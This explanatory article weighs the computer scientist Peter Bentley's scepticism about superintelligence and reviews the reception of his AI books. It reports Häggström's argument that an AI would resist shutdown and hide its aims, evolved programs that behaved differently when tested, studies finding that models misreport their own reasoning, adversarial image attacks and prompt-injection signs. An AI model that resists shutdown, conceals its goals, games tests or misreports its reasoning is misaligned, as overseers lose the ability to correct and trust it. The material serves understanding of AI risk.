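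Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, examined five well-known cases, including the Dartmouth proposal and Searle's Chinese room. They found that experts were generally overconfident and poor at predicting dates. This supports Bentley's distrust of forecasts, but it is equally a reason to distrust a confident forecast that superintelligence will never come.

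Some recent forecasts have instead underestimated AI progress. When the survey's organisers repeated it in 2023, the date for even odds was 2047, 13 years earlier than in the 2022 survey. In 2021, forecasters recruited by the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt expected the best AI to score about 13% on MATH, a set of competition problems, by mid-2022, but it scored 50%.

Bentley had told the workshop that it was irrational even to imagine superintelligence emerging, because each new algorithm takes hard work, solves one problem and then stops improving. In his chapter for the collection by Bentley and colleagues, Häggström answered that the human brain already runs an algorithm with open-ended abilities. He argued that evolution is unlikely to have found the best possible arrangement of matter for intelligence, so better ones probably exist, and a computer could in principle simulate them.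 He thought superintelligence might take decades or centuries, or never arrive, but that ruling it out took dogmatic faith. Bentley's certainty is harder to defend because he concedes in his own essay that no mathematics can predict what a new AI design will be able to do.

### Would AI want to harm people?

Even if people built a superintelligence, Bentley sees no evidence that it would want to hurt them. He suspects that people who fear this are projecting human violence onto machines. He expects people to shape AI to suit their needs, as they have shaped crops, livestock and pets, and points out that cats and dogs aren't planning to kill everyone. He thinks a more advanced AI would be so much a part of society that it would no more want to kill people than to kill itself.

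Häggström's chapter describes how an AI could be dangerous without malice. He uses the philosopher Nick Bostrom's thought experiment about an AI that runs a paperclip factory, becomes superintelligent and turns the planet into paperclips. He argues that almost any goal is compatible with any level of intelligence, so a very intelligent system needn't have goals that people would find sensible. He also argues that certain intermediate aims help with almost any goal. The paperclip AI can't make more paperclips if someone switches it off, so it has a reason to resist. It has similar reasons to acquire resources, improve itself and hide its aims until nobody can stop it.

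It also has a reason to keep its goal. If it considered protecting ecosystems instead, it would judge the change by its present goal and reject it because it would lead to fewer paperclips. So people would have to get the goal right beforehand. Häggström admits that this theory is open to revision. The theory best fits a system that pursues one fixed goal in everything it does, and nobody knows how closely future AI will resemble that.

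The comparison with pets also has a problem. People could breed dogs to suit themselves because they were more capable than dogs, but a superintelligence would be more capable than people. Living closely with a cleverer species doesn't guarantee good treatment either, as the example of livestock shows.

Breeding can go wrong even while people are in charge. Bentley, with many others, co-wrote *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018), which appeared in the same month as his essay. The paper likens evolutionary algorithms to animal breeding and collects cases in which the fitness function rewarded something its designer never intended. Karl Sims scored simulated creatures on their average speed, hoping they would evolve to walk. Instead, they evolved to be tall and rigid, and gained speed by falling over. Another team scored programs by how closely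 their output matched a set of target files. One program deleted the files, which gave it and every other program a perfect score.

The case most relevant to safety is Charles Ofria's attempt to stop a population of self-copying programs from getting any faster at copying. He tested each mutant separately and removed any that copied faster than its parent, but speeds began to rise anyway. The programs had evolved to stop copying when they received the test's inputs, so they passed and then copied quickly outside the test. When he randomised the inputs, programs evolved that did their speed-boosting tasks only some of the time, so they could pass by chance. He finally succeeded by tracking copying rates along each line of descent.

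These programs did what the score rewarded and had no desires of their own. In every case here, the researchers noticed and corrected the problem. In Bentley's own example, the method worked well. Professional designers had told him that a computer could never invent a table. He scored designs on practical criteria, such as having a flat top and staying upright under a load, and one of the evolved tables was still in use nearly two decades later.

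Bentley found scores that captured what makes a table useful. The other cases show how easily a score can miss what its designer wants, which counts against the idea that AI will naturally come to fit people's needs.

### Safety rules for each use

Bentley still wants safety rules and certification for every use of AI in which a failure could kill someone. In his essay, he asks where the road tests for driverless cars are, along with new driving tests for their owners and a standard signal to tell pedestrians that a car has seen them. He also wants rules to stop AI-targeted news from polarising the public. An AI that keeps learning should have to requalify repeatedly, as human pilots do, because passing a test once doesn't show that it would pass again.

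These proposals are good whatever one thinks of superintelligence, and requalifying has become more important as companies update their models every few weeks. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 also sets stricter requirements for particular high-risk uses. Certification by use works less well for a general-purpose model, which people may use in thousands of ways its developer never listed, so the Act has separate rules for such models.

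Bentley thinks talk of an AI takeover gets in the way of this work. It distracts from present dangers, which could lead to deaths, and he fears that hype will bring stifling regulation and then another AI winter. In *On optimism and pessimism standing at the brink of the great AI breakthrough*, Häggström (2024) grants that too much pessimism can make people give up, but notes that too much optimism can lead them to press ahead with unsafe technology, and that excess caution is less obviously catastrophic. Governments can also address present dangers and the risk of a takeover at the same time, since certifying a driverless car doesn't prevent anyone from studying how to control a much more capable AI.

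## How the book was received, and Bentley's later book on AI

### Endorsements and reviews

Four academics endorsed Bentley's book for its publisher. Steven Pinker, who had opened the 2017 workshop where Bentley spoke, called it "lucid, balanced and engaging" and complained that much commentary treats AI as black magic. Dario Floreano, who directs a robotics laboratory at the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology in Lausanne, liked its anecdotes and found it hard to put down. The others were Owen Holland, a professor of cognitive robotics at the University of Sussex, and Josh Bongard of the University of Vermont. Bongard works on evolutionary robotics and Floreano co-wrote a book on the subject, so two of the four work close to Bentley's specialty. Publishers usually ask for endorsements from people likely to give them, so these are better evidence of Bentley's standing among his colleagues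 than of the book's merits.

The most substantial review is Brian Clegg's, written for Popular Science Books in July 2020. He gave the book four stars and complimented Bentley, a professor, on writing like a science writer. He also praised Bentley for keeping worry about "impending AI doom" within reason. That praise partly reflected Clegg's own view that AI was brilliant at specific tasks but lacked the core of intelligence. Many people would have agreed with him that summer, a few weeks after the GPT-3 paper was released.

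The magazine *How It Works* reviewed the book that September. It received little other published attention, and seems to have had no review in an academic journal or a national newspaper. That is normal for a pocket guide in a series, but the roboticist Mattiussi had reviewed Bentley's first popular book, *Digital Biology*, at length for academic readers.

### What readers thought

In April 2026 the Goodreads page for the Turkish edition, which also carries reviews of the British one, showed 54 ratings. Four readers gave the book five stars, 31 gave it four, 16 gave it three, and three gave it two, for an average of just under 3.7. The American edition had 13 ratings, averaging 3.9.

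Most of the written reviews describe the book as a clear primer. Reidman rated its difficulty 1.5 out of five, and a reader who had studied AI at university enjoyed the history because the course had left it out. The harshest reviewer, writing in January 2025, found the book hard to digest because Bentley crammed too much into too little space. They wouldn't recommend it to people who are merely curious or who already know something about AI, though they liked the reading list.

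The same reader called the title misleading because robotics is rarely the main subject. The contents list partly supports this complaint, since only Lesson 3 is mainly about robots, although parts of several other lessons cover them. Clegg had been pleased that the book covered robots at all, because few of the many recent books on AI did.

Clegg's own complaints were more technical. He thought Bentley said too little about why an AI's decisions are hard to explain, how easily people can fool image recognition, and how many examples it needs. Researchers knew about all three problems well before 2020.

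### Explaining an AI's decision

An engineer can print out every weight in a neural network and still not know why it gave a particular answer, because the answer depends on a huge number of weights at once. This makes it hard to tell a sound decision from a lucky one. Asking the AI to explain itself isn't a reliable check either. New Atlas' *Why AI can't drive your car* describes an Anthropic study that found chatbots often misreport their own reasoning.

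In the 2025 study, the researchers traced how one of the company's models, Claude 3.5 Haiku, added 36 and 59. One set of units estimated the rough total, while another worked out that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 must end in 5. Together they gave 95. But when the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, its reply described adding the last digits and carrying the one, the method taught in school. The model had learned one method for doing sums and, separately, the usual way of explaining them. The answer was right in this case, but a false explanation of a medical diagnosis could hide a mistake.

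To find this out, the researchers replaced parts of the network with simpler parts whose activity people could label, such as "ends in 5". They drew a diagram of which parts influenced which, then suppressed some of the corresponding activity in the original model to check that the answer changed as they expected from the diagram. The method gave them a satisfying account of only about a quarter of the prompts, and even a short prompt could take hours to analyze.

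Many newer models write out their reasoning before they answer, which gives useful but incomplete evidence of how they reached the answer. Another Anthropic team tested this in 2025 by slipping hints about the answer into questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, the hint appeared in its written reasoning only 25% of the time. The figure for R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, was 39%. In September 2026, Osborne and Barez (2026), in *Flying blind into the AI age*, still saw an urgent need for better tools to measure the safety of advanced AI.

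### Fooling image recognition

In April 2021 a Tesla owner posted a video of his car stopping by itself for a stop sign that was part of a photograph of a police officer on a billboard. Huckins reports that Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, saw a basic weakness of AI in the incident. It is easy to train a computer to recognise a red octagon with a white border, but very hard to teach it what a billboard is. *Tesla's Full Self-Driving Tech Keeps Getting Fooled by the Moon*, from UCF, notes that other Teslas made similar mistakes.

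Objects in unexpected places also confused the software. In 2018, when researchers pasted an elephant into a picture of a living room, it began to misidentify other things in the room. John Tsotsos, one of the researchers, explained in Quanta Magazine's *Machine Learning Confronts the Elephant in the Room* that everything is connected to everything at the top of the network, so a feature anywhere in the picture can interfere with any part of the output. A person confused by a glimpse of something knows to look again. Since 2025 some models have been able to do something similar by zooming in on part of a picture before answering.

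People can also fool a network on purpose, with changes too small to see. A single unit shows how. An attacker who raises every input with a positive weight by a small amount ε, and lowers every input with a negative weight by the same amount, increases the unit's weighted total by

ε(|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|)

A small colour photograph has about 150,000 inputs. Suppose every weight is either 0.01 or −0.01, and the attacker changes each input by 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. The total rises by 150,000 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 15, which is enough to move the unit's output from 0.0006 (a confident no) to 0.9994 (a confident yes). Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out, typically moving the total by about 0.04. In 2014 Ian Goodfellow and colleagues at Google used this idea on a photograph that a network had classified as a panda with 58% confidence. After the change, the network classified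 it as a gibbon with 99% confidence.

The main defence is to include doctored pictures in the training data. In 2024 Brian Bartoldson and colleagues trained a network that correctly classified 74% of a standard set of tiny images under attack, and they estimated that people would get about 90% right. This is real progress, but the task is easy because there are only ten kinds of object.

Newer systems that understand language can also be misled by text they read. In 2025 Luis Burbano and colleagues placed signs with written commands in view of vehicles steered by such systems, which often obeyed the commands. The same year, researchers from several AI companies tested 12 published defences against malicious instructions to language models and got past most of them more than 90% of the time.

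AI has become very good with ordinary pictures, though. In *How AI finally won its war on CAPTCHA images* (BBC Science Focus, 2024), Bentley wrote that AI could solve most of the picture puzzles websites use to keep out bots. He put its accuracy at 96%, compared with 50–86% for people. Clegg's complaint is therefore still a good one when someone has a reason to attack the system or the scene is unusual, but it is weaker otherwise.

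### Learning from a few examples

Clegg wrote that image recognition needs millions of examples while a child needs only a handful. The network that won the 2012 photograph-labelling contest trained on 1.2 million pictures in 1,000 categories, or about 1,200 per category.

Brenden Lake, Ruslan Salakhutdinov and Joshua Tenenbaum measured the gap in 2015 with handwritten characters from unfamiliar alphabets. They showed people one example of a character and asked them to find another among 20 choices. People got 4.5% wrong, a standard neural network got 13.5% wrong, and a program that treated each character as a series of pen strokes got 3.3% wrong. The program did well because its designers had built in knowledge of how people write, which suggests that a learner with the right assumptions needs much less data.

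Researchers have since found that a network needs fewer examples of any one thing if it is first trained on an enormous general collection of data. In 2021 OpenAI trained a model called CLIP on 400 million captioned pictures from the internet. CLIP then matched a well-known older network on the contest's photographs without using any of the 1.2 million labelled examples. The models that improved over ten plays of a board game had also first been trained on a large general collection.

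The total amount of data has gone up, however. Leading language models learn from trillions of words, while a child hears perhaps 100 million by the early teens. The comparison isn't perfectly fair, since a child also sees, touches and moves, and starts with a brain shaped by evolution.

Some researchers are trying to close the gap directly:

- Wai Keen Vong and colleagues (2024) trained a network on 61 hours of video from a camera on one child's head, along with the words the child heard. It could then pick the right picture for a word from four choices 62% of the time, when guessing would give 25%.
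- Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025) trained a very small network on 1,000 hard Sudoku puzzles and many shuffled copies of them. It solved 87% of new ones.

Both results show that networks can learn something from modest data, but neither comes close to a child's general ability. Clegg's point therefore still holds for learning from scratch, though no longer for teaching a trained model something new.

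### The 2024 book

Bentley (2024) returned to the subject after ChatGPT's release in *Artificial Intelligence in Byte-sized Chunks*. Michael O'Mara published the 224-page book on 20 June 2024. It covers the history of AI one system at a time, from Turochamp, a 1948 chess program, to ChatGPT and Google's Gemini, and describes the people who built each one. An early example is the small wheeled robots that the neurophysiologist Grey Walter built in the 1940s. Bentley reports that Walter likened their brains to two sensory neurons, one for light and one for touch.

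The publisher's description says the book ends with AIs that have "more neurons than the human brain". This probably confuses neurons with the connections between them. The brain has about 86 billion neurons, but the large numbers that companies give for their models are counts of weights, which are more like connections, and the brain has at least 100 trillion of those. The claim is also an odd selling point for a book by Bentley, who had argued in 2018 that adding neurons doesn't make an AI cleverer without the right structure.

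The book's description covers both benefits and dangers. The dangers it lists, fake images and false information "in the wrong hands", come from people misusing AI. It also advertises a look at the future, but doesn't mention AGI or a takeover. The book has received even less comment than its predecessor. By May 2026, 19 people had rated it on Goodreads, ten of them with four stars, and nobody had reviewed it there.

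### Has Bentley changed his mind?

There is no public sign that he has. His bluntest statement is on a book-recommendation site, where Bentley tells readers who want to know what can go wrong with AI, "don't read about singularities or other such nonsense". A singularity here means the arrival of runaway AI. He also praises a book by the sociologist Harry Collins and calls algorithmic attempts at intelligence "frequently pretty stupid". The page is undated, but he says in it that he has been writing popular science for 20 years and doing research for 25. If he was counting from *Digital Biology* in 2001 and his doctorate in 1996, the page dates from about 2021, before ChatGPT.

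He already held this view after AlphaGo's victory in 2016, when he told Inside Science that playing games is "a hugely simple task". Unlike the real world, a game has a clear winner and a closed set of possibilities.

Since ChatGPT's release, Bentley has mostly written short answers to readers' questions for BBC Science Focus. The magazine's *Dr Peter Bentley* page lists articles on subjects from cold batteries to space elevators. Several are about AI, but none are about AGI or an AI takeover. The AI articles suggest that he updates his view of what AI can do on particular tasks but remains doubtful about anything broader. He readily accepted that AI had beaten the picture puzzles, and he expected it to defeat the more advanced checks behind them too.

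He was much more sceptical about humanoid robots. In BBC Science Focus' *The real reason big tech broke the promise of humanoid robots*, he wrote that mass production was "well beyond the horizon". He compared it to self-driving cars, which he said almost every manufacturer had abandoned as too difficult and costly. Several carmakers did give up, but Waymo, which isn't a carmaker, now runs a large driverless service. Humanoids have also progressed faster than he expected. The Chinese company UBTECH sent more than 1,000 to factories in 2025, according to Briefly's *Humanoid robots step up their game*. That is still very few compared with the roughly 540,000 industrial robots of all kinds that factories installed in 2024, and factories are far simpler environments than homes.

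His remarks on creativity have aged less well. In *AI will make a huge impact on the film industry* (BBC Science Focus, probably 2024), he argued that AI can't produce much original work because it trains on existing work. People can reasonably disagree about what counts as original in film, but his reasoning would apply equally to mathematics, and AI trained on existing mathematics has since proved theorems that nobody had been able to prove.
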